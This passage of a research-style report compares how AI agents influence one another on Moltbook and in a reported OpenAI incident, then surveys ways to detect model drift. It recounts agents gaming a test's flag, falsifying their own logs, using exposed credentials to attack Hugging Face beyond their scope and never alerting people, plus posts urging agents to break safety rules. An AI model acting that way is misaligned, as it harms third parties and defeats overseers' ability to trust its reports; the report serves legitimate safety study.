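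At least two other things could have lowered the similarity. Agents often introduced themselves in their first days, and an introduction resembles a persona description. Token orders, which made up 57% of all posts in the dataset, barely resemble any persona description. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts score 0.35 and its token orders score 0.05. If 30% of its posts after the reward are token orders, its average falls to 0.26, even though its ordinary posts haven't changed. Repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post by each agent, with token orders removed, would show how much of the fall is linked to the reward.

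Feng and colleagues also conclude that agents post more after a reward. About 60% of the most popular agents' posts came after their best-rated one, but the share fell to about 35% in the middle of the popularity ranking. If votes had no effect and any of an agent's n posts were equally likely to be the best-rated, the expected share would be (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten. So the 35% is about what chance would produce for agents with few posts. The 60% is too high to be explained by chance, but it could result from an early burst of votes followed by weeks of posting.

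### Why the Moltbook studies differ

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) studied 27,269 agents over the first nine days. It found that 88.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, no exchange went more than four levels deep, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. These results help explain the small effect of comments, since an agent that comments once and never sees a reply has little opportunity to be persuaded. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) also found low reciprocity.

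Posts could still affect an agent's immediate response. Zhang and colleagues examined responses to posts they classed as attacks, such as appeals to agents to break free of their safety rules. The agent complied in 4.9% of the responses, warned others or reported the post in 7.5%, and discussed the appeal as philosophy in 17.0%. An average over an agent's next 20 posts could easily miss a single act of compliance.

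| Study | Period in 2026 | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5&#124;Li, Li and Zhou | Launch to 8 February | Posts before and after a comment, with a random baseline | No movement towards the other agent's post |
| S6&#124;Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Posts before and after a reward, without a baseline | Less similarity to the agent's own persona |
| S2&#124;Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Who replied to whom | Short, mostly one-way exchanges |

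The results are compatible because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards any other agent. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the movement in *MoltNet* as a return to broader behaviour from the models' training data, which wouldn't require influence from other agents. The periods also matter, because Li, Li and Zhou stopped collecting data the day before the flood of token orders and removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times, whereas *MoltNet* includes the flood.

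### Accounts steered by people

All these studies treat an account as an agent, but a person may have decided what it posted. Owners can tell their agents what to write, and a security flaw in Moltbook's early days let people post directly as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same token order 2,411 times under 136 names.

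Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human steering from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person's requests would make the intervals irregular. His measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = (standard deviation of the intervals) / (average interval).

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.18 for intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts, and 1.21 for intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 3.7 and 12 hours. Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, the paper's cutoff for autonomous posting, and 54.8% were above 1, its cutoff for human-influenced posting.

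These percentages are uncertain because an autonomous agent may not post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is about √(1 − p), or 0.87 for an agent that posts one time in four. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the time. The site also shut down for 44 hours. If the calculation includes this gap, an agent that made 20 posts in total, exactly four hours apart except for the gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. Conversely, a person's automated spam program could look autonomous.

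The shutdown also helped check the method because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts active in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that people were watching those accounts more closely. Ning Li also traced six widely discussed phenomena, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

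Human steering can make agents seem to influence each other more or less than they do. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the data. If they were programs that posted without reading, they would make agents look less responsive than they are. But if one owner gives 100 agents a new instruction, their posts may change together and look like a norm spreading among them.

### A message board among isolated agents

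The July 2026 incident at OpenAI left far more detailed records, including the written reasoning of many agents. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

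OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other, but they shared an internal software service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages.

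On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

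### How findings and conduct spread

Much of the information that spread was usable. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They also concluded from the test's published description that a scorer would read their logs and reject such answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such check, so submitting the flag would have earned a perfect score. The false assumption spread on the board, and the agents spent much of their later work, including the attack, trying to get around the supposed check.

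The agents corrected another false claim quickly. When their computing environments began to restart unexpectedly, one agent claimed to have found a pattern and predicted the next wave of restarts. The prediction failed, and other agents rejected the theory. The agents could not test the assumption about the scorer in a similar way, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

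Work also passed between agents that ran for different lengths of time. About ten hours after the board began, its founding agent gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed on parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

The attack grew in steps. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next day it found a way to read private data on the company's servers, and another agent repeated the result and shared it. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Agents that arrived during this period joined very quickly. The attack faded after a large group of agents stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside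 the board ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from a harmless convention. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. The idea spread to others, and when another mailbox appeared, an agent inspected it and, seven minutes later, made its own, writing in its reasoning that it would use the new convention. Someone who searched only for mailboxes would have mistaken the second agent's independent invention for copying.

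A method agents used to falsify parts of their own logs also spread through shared files. Agents used it successfully in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

### Reasons for joining and recorded refusals

The investigators had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

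| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents described the attack as useful for their own task, and they learned from the board that it was working. This looks more like using information than simply imitating others. But some agents also seem to have been influenced by the example of others. One noted that the attack was outside its scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run a risky experiment for the group, occasionally under pressure from others. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that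 training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated assignments from the board as legitimate instructions.

Agents often wrote that their actions were unintended or out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

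Agents could also restrain each other through the same board that spread the attack, though they rarely raised objections. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

These counts don't give a general refusal rate. The transcripts come from agents that had used or read the board, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find it. They are weak evidence of what the tens of thousands of other agents would have done.

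### Limits of the investigation

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and that its summaries often reflected the point of view of the agent being described. They did not have time to check the classification of reasons carefully, and they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

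The transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The investigators could not run the internal model and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

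### Comparing the two cases

Influence was much easier to see at OpenAI, and the two settings differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Moltbook | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Different personas and owners | Similar tests, and a shared obstacle |
| Memory | Short visits to a changing feed, plus each agent's own notes | Runs of up to several days, plus a lasting shared archive |
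| Usable information | Mostly opinions, promotions and introductions | Working code, credentials and test results |
| Models | Chosen by each owner | About 95% the same model |

A working method helps every agent facing the same obstacle, while a post about consciousness gives an agent with another purpose little reason to change what it is doing. The archive also preserved conventions after the agents that invented them had stopped running, and agents that found the board after 13 July adopted an earlier system for signing messages. Similarity between models could make one agent's notes easier for another to use, but it could also lead agents to the same idea independently.

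The Moltbook studies mostly average over thousands of accounts, which makes influence easier to miss. The investigators instead looked for traces of particular events among agents that had found the board, so they were more likely to find influence.

Neither case isolates observation as the cause of a change in behaviour. On Moltbook, nobody randomly assigned what agents read. Agents chose which posts to answer, and owners could change their agents' instructions at any time. At OpenAI, the agents shared a model, a test and a reason to cheat, so many might have acted alike without reading each other's messages.

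Events before the attack support this possibility. On 6 July, OpenAI moved its agents to a fresh copy of the shared service, which erased the messages earlier agents had left. Within two days, new agents had started leaving messages, and the founder of the main message board didn't know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier. The agents therefore didn't need to see others communicate this way before doing it themselves. Training may have contributed, since OpenAI says agents had used such boards during training since May.

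The board's effect on capability is clearer than its effect on traits. Agents used credentials and code they had obtained from others, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Participation jumped after the successful break-in. Other agents' conduct may have made the new participants more willing to attack, or they may have been willing already and now had a way to do it. The controlled games showed that agents can follow peers they observe even when the peers' moves add little information, but those games used a different model and much simpler choices.

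To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could restore an agent's context from just before it read about the attack and continue it many times in a sealed simulation. Every copy would get the same technical information, but only some would read that other agents were taking part. If those copies joined more often than the rest, the other agents' example would have had an effect beyond that of the technical information.

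## How drift is detected and measured

A model's test score depends partly on the prompt, the harness (the program that runs the model, gives it tools and extracts its answers) and the judge that grades the answers. If any of these changes between two tests, the score can change even if the model hasn't. When the model has changed, a lower score can mean that it has lost an ability or only that it has stopped using it.

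### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute from 2023 shows that a change in a model's habits can easily be mistaken for lost capability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Both were first asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%.

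Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the results suggested a loss of capability.

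In a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, Chen and colleagues still found that accuracy fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply was four characters long, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three-quarters of the gap appeared only when the prompt asked for reasoning, which only the March version gave.

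The 84% seems to contradict the claim that the March version was guessing, because if the primes were the same in both tests, that version must have recognised about 70% of the composites. The tests probably used different kinds of composites, which would explain the result. To rule out shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, whereas about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor that small, and more than half are even. The March version could probably spot a small factor but not test a number without one.

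In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to draw out the capability. A tester can check this by trying several prompts on each version and comparing the best results. If the best scores match, the model's behavior has changed but its capability has not. If the new version scores lower with every prompt, it is more likely to have lost capability, though an untried prompt may still work better.

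The harness caused a similar problem with code. GPT-4's June version added ordinary text around its programs, and Chen and colleagues counted only replies that ran exactly as written. A harness that removed the extra text would have tested the programs themselves. But the stricter score is also useful, since a product that ran the model's replies directly would have stopped working.

### Judges that change

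A change in the judge can look just like drift. Suppose 20% of an agent's replies are flattering. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives a rate of

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%.

If an update makes the judge flag 12% of the harmless replies, the share of all replies it flags rises to 27.6%, although the agent hasn't changed. To catch this, a developer can keep a set of old replies and have the judge grade them again in every round. If those grades change, the judge has drifted, and the developer has to grade replies from both versions of the agent with the same version of the judge before comparing them.

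Using the same judge to grade a model before and after a change only partly cancels the judge's biases. False alarms cancel if their rate stays the same, but missed cases still shrink the measured difference. With the first judge above, a real rise of 10 points would appear as 8.5. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel out, but accepts that a change entirely within the judge's blind spots would go unnoticed.

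Random error by the judge was a smaller problem. Kaplan's judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it graded them twice, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models, which answer differently each time, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

### How many tasks a test needs

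Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 80% to 75%, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each version attempts its own random sample of independent tasks, the number per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a one-point fall, from 80% to 79%, would take more than 25,000 tasks per version. Comparing neighbouring generations would therefore miss a steady loss of one point per generation. A comparison with a frozen copy of the original model needs only about 1,090 tasks per version once the loss reaches five points.

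Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each task, because tasks that are hard for both versions contribute nothing to the comparison. If 10% of all tasks are passed only by the old version and 5% only by the new one, about 460 tasks are enough to detect the 5-point drop.

A test needs even more tasks when the tasks are related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the shared passages. Bringing it back down to the original figure would take about nine times as many questions. Agent tests have the same problem when many tasks come from one software project.

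A null test compares a model with itself to show how large a difference noise alone can produce. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two tests of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan ran null tests on self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task needs. Two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about three points.

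Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift each test would detect 80% of the time. A finding of no drift means little without this figure. With 30 questions in six wordings each, it was about three points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more mixed answers. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

### Testing again and again

A developer who tests for drift after every training round will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests of an unchanged model have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. If the number of tests is known in advance, dividing the 5% by that number keeps the overall chance at or below 5%.

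Sequential tests don't require the number of rounds to be fixed in advance. The developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each round by a factor that averages at most 1 if the model hasn't changed. One valid factor is 1/(2√p), where p is the probability that an unchanged model would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. A round with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the model never changes, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

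This guarantee requires the factor to average at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Reusing one old sample as the baseline breaks that condition, because an unusual baseline makes every later sample look different. Drawing a new sample from the frozen model each round avoids this.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence in a similar way. It sends 800 short requests to a model at regular intervals and compares the replies with a stored baseline. In controlled trials, it needed only one check to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling.

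The monitor replaces its baseline after each alarm. This suits sudden changes, but a developer who wants to measure gradual drift must also keep the original baseline.

### Comparing output distributions

A tester can look for any change in a model's outputs without choosing a capability or trait in advance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several completions of the same prompts from two models and compare how similar they are within each model and between the two. In their most effective version, the similarity k of two completions is the number of positions where they have the same token. The distance between models P and Q is

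D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)],

where P′ and Q′ are further samples from the same models. If two completions from one model match at 20 positions on average, and completions from different models match at 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To find out whether this could be chance, the tester shuffles the completions between the models many times and recalculates the distance.

With 10 completions for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark. It could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the prompts. After a Llama model trained on code for 42 steps, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time.

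*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the method less reliable. Its statistical power stayed below 20% for smaller models with reduced precision. Copies of the same model running on different software could also differ substantially, which a tester might mistake for a change of model. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama services differed from Meta's published weights, but some of those 11 may have differed only in how they ran the model.

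Token probabilities reveal smaller changes than output text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x", requested one token, and compared the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They tested this on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a changed model shows a larger difference than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

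| Method | AUC | Estimated cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals of the last two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities is their lower cost. Many of the changes were smaller than those in Gao and colleagues' trials, which helps explain the low score for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, but the LoRA runs used a very low learning rate, so ordinary LoRA training may be easier to detect.

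Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned token probabilities. For services that don't, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model noticeably changes how often each appears. A tester who has a reference copy of the model can instead use the rank test described in *DiFR* (2025), which ranks each of the service's outputs among about 100 outputs from the copy. If the two models match, the ranks should be evenly spread.

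None of these methods can show whether a change matters. In a pipeline that retrains its agents every month, the weights change by design, and a sensitive enough test will always detect it. Distribution tests are more useful there for the parts that should stay fixed, such as a judge or teacher that another company hosts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats detecting configuration changes in a service that keeps the same model name as a separate problem from detecting a substituted model.

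### Diversity and rare cases

An agent can keep its average score while the range of things it does shrinks. One measure of that range is the entropy of its actions:

H = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of action a. An agent that uses four actions equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it uses one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, its entropy is 1.36 bits.

An agent with lower entropy can perform better. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports the entropy of agents that repair software. One based on GPT-4o had the highest entropy, 5.76 bits, and solved 19.8% of its tasks, while one based on Claude 4 had 5.26 bits and solved 59.0%. An agent whose program follows a fixed sequence of steps had an entropy of zero and solved 40.7%. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check what disappeared, but it is a problem only if the agent still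 needed it.

Entropy also changes little when an agent stops taking a rare action. If the action made up 0.1% of the agent's total, entropy falls by about 0.01 bits at most, even if the action was essential, such as asking a person before deleting data. A developer has to test such cases separately, because a random sample of 1,090 tasks would contain only about 11 examples of a situation that arises 1% of the time.

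Testing an agent several times on each problem can reveal a loss of variety in its capabilities. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving any problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% accuracy. With four attempts at each problem, the first agent solves 94% of them at least once, while the second still solves 50%. If training turns the first agent into the second, average accuracy stays the same, but the agent can no longer solve half the problems.

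### Comparing activations before and after training

With access to the weights, a developer can look for a trait in the activations of the model's layers. The developer first finds a direction v that separates responses with the trait from responses without it, for example by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. The shift after training, averaged over m test prompts, is

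s = (1/m) Σ [h_after(xᵢ) − h_before(xᵢ)] · v,

where h(xᵢ) stands for the activations on prompt xᵢ. According to Kaplan, Nghiem and colleagues built such a monitor on four kinds of fine-tuning data, and it separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly on three kinds it had not seen. It detected the change at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers did, so it gave no earlier warning.

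Activations can show a change that a behavioural test misses. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The second and third columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model declined unneeded resources or power, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last two show how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

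| Harmful share of training data | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The activations moved steadily as the harmful share grew. A developer who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have found no drift, though the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning off. Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning off, so they unsurprisingly matched the model's behaviour in that mode, and they don't show what happens inside the model while it reasons. Testing behaviour in both modes would also have revealed the drift, without access to the weights.

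An activation monitor covers only traits whose direction in the model's activations someone has found. Blank and colleagues traced much of subliminal learning to a single steering vector, so such a monitor might detect a trait the model learned from unrelated data, if the developer knew which trait to look for.

### Tracing a trait to its teacher

The most reliable evidence of lineage is a record of which model wrote each training example. Without one, a tester can compare how two agents work. Oderinwale converted the trajectories of ten software agents into sequences of actions such as searching, editing and running tests. A classifier then matched new trajectories to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

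Part of this success came from the agents' harnesses. The classifier recognised agents with fixed programs almost perfectly but often confused GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in the same harness. Its accuracy at telling apart models in the same harness is therefore probably lower than 85.7%.

Oderinwale studied lineage by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model trained on Claude's trajectories. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents' action frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common.

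| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

The student was much closer to its teacher than successive models in a family were to each other. But this is a single pair, and the comparison lacks the most useful control, the Qwen model before distillation in the same harness. Without it, it is unclear how much of the similarity came from Claude's trajectories. The choice of harness can also distort drift measurements in general. In the last row, changing the harness moved the same model twice the distance between teacher and student.

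The student's action entropy was 0.41 bits lower than its teacher's, equivalent to a drop of about 25% in the number of equally likely actions. This is consistent with a student that learned its teacher's most common behaviors and lost some of the less common ones, but one training run is not enough to establish how often distillation has this effect.

Oderinwale also suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed. The student's trajectories shared 0.204 of the teacher's tool patterns when they passed and 0.193 when they failed. This gap of about 0.01 is weak evidence for this, especially since the tasks the student passed may have been easier and called for more standard procedures.

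Similarity alone can't prove that one model learned from another. To establish the cause, a developer has to retrain the student model with different responses, as in post-training diffing.

### Monitoring agents that train on each other's trajectories

Suppose a company runs a planner, several coding agents and a reviewer, and retrains them every month on each other's successful trajectories. Before the first retraining, it should save each agent's weights and prompts, the harness, the tools, the judge, and a set of graded replies for checking the judge. It also needs a fixed set of test tasks that never enters the pipeline. Otherwise the agents would train on their own work on those tasks, and later scores would rise because they had seen the solutions.

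For every trajectory, the company should log which agent version wrote it, whose messages were in that agent's context, and which models later trained on it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used a log of each message's author, reader and route to separate a persuader's direct influence from the influence other agents passed on. The agents' actions did not always match their messages, so the log should include both. The company should also keep the trajectories its filter rejects, because leaving them out of the training data can also affect a student model.

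Each month, the company first checks its measurements by having the judge grade the stored replies again and the frozen agents repeat part of the test. The current and frozen agents then attempt the same tasks on the same servers, because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results could differ by up to about three points between servers. The test should cover ordinary tasks, a separate set of rare but important ones, and questions about traits, with reasoning on and off. Where agents take over each other's unfinished work, the company can use a measure like the goal-drift score to check whether they return to the assigned goal.

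The company should report these results separately instead of combining them into a single score like Rath's Agent Stability Index. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although two of the traits clearly did.

Testing each agent both with an empty context and with its usual messages and notes separates changes in the weights from context conditioning. Suppose the agents skip a required check at these rates:

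| | Empty context | Usual messages and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 5% | 15% |
| Current agent | 12% | 30% |

Retraining alone added 7 points and context alone added 10. Together they added 25, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the retrained agent also responds more strongly to what it reads. Confirming that 8-point difference would take about 600 separate tasks in each of the four conditions.

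Comparing the current agent with the original shows how much drift has built up, and comparing it with last month's version helps date the change. Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold for amplification suits a noisy grader, but a developer would want a much lower threshold for skipped safety checks, and enough tasks to detect a change that small reliably.

Finding the cause of drift takes several additional training runs, so it makes sense only after an alarm. The company can train another copy of last month's agent on the same number of trajectories from the frozen agents. If both copies drift equally, the cause is probably the fine-tuning itself. If only the copy trained on current peers drifts, the company can identify the source by replacing one peer's trajectories at a time.

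The tests would still miss some drift. They cover only traits that someone thought to include, and a trait that depends on a trigger, like the habit of switching to French after a female name, will not appear unless a test contains the trigger. A behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan could not rule this out, although the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. The frozen agents also already contain whatever they learned from other models before the company saved them.

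Tests of single agents would also miss behaviour that emerges only in a group, like the attack that spread across OpenAI's message board. To detect this behaviour, the company would have to run the entire pipeline in a sealed environment, once with the frozen agents and once with the current ones. Each run counts as only one independent observation, however many messages the agents exchange, so few developers could do enough runs to detect a change of five points.
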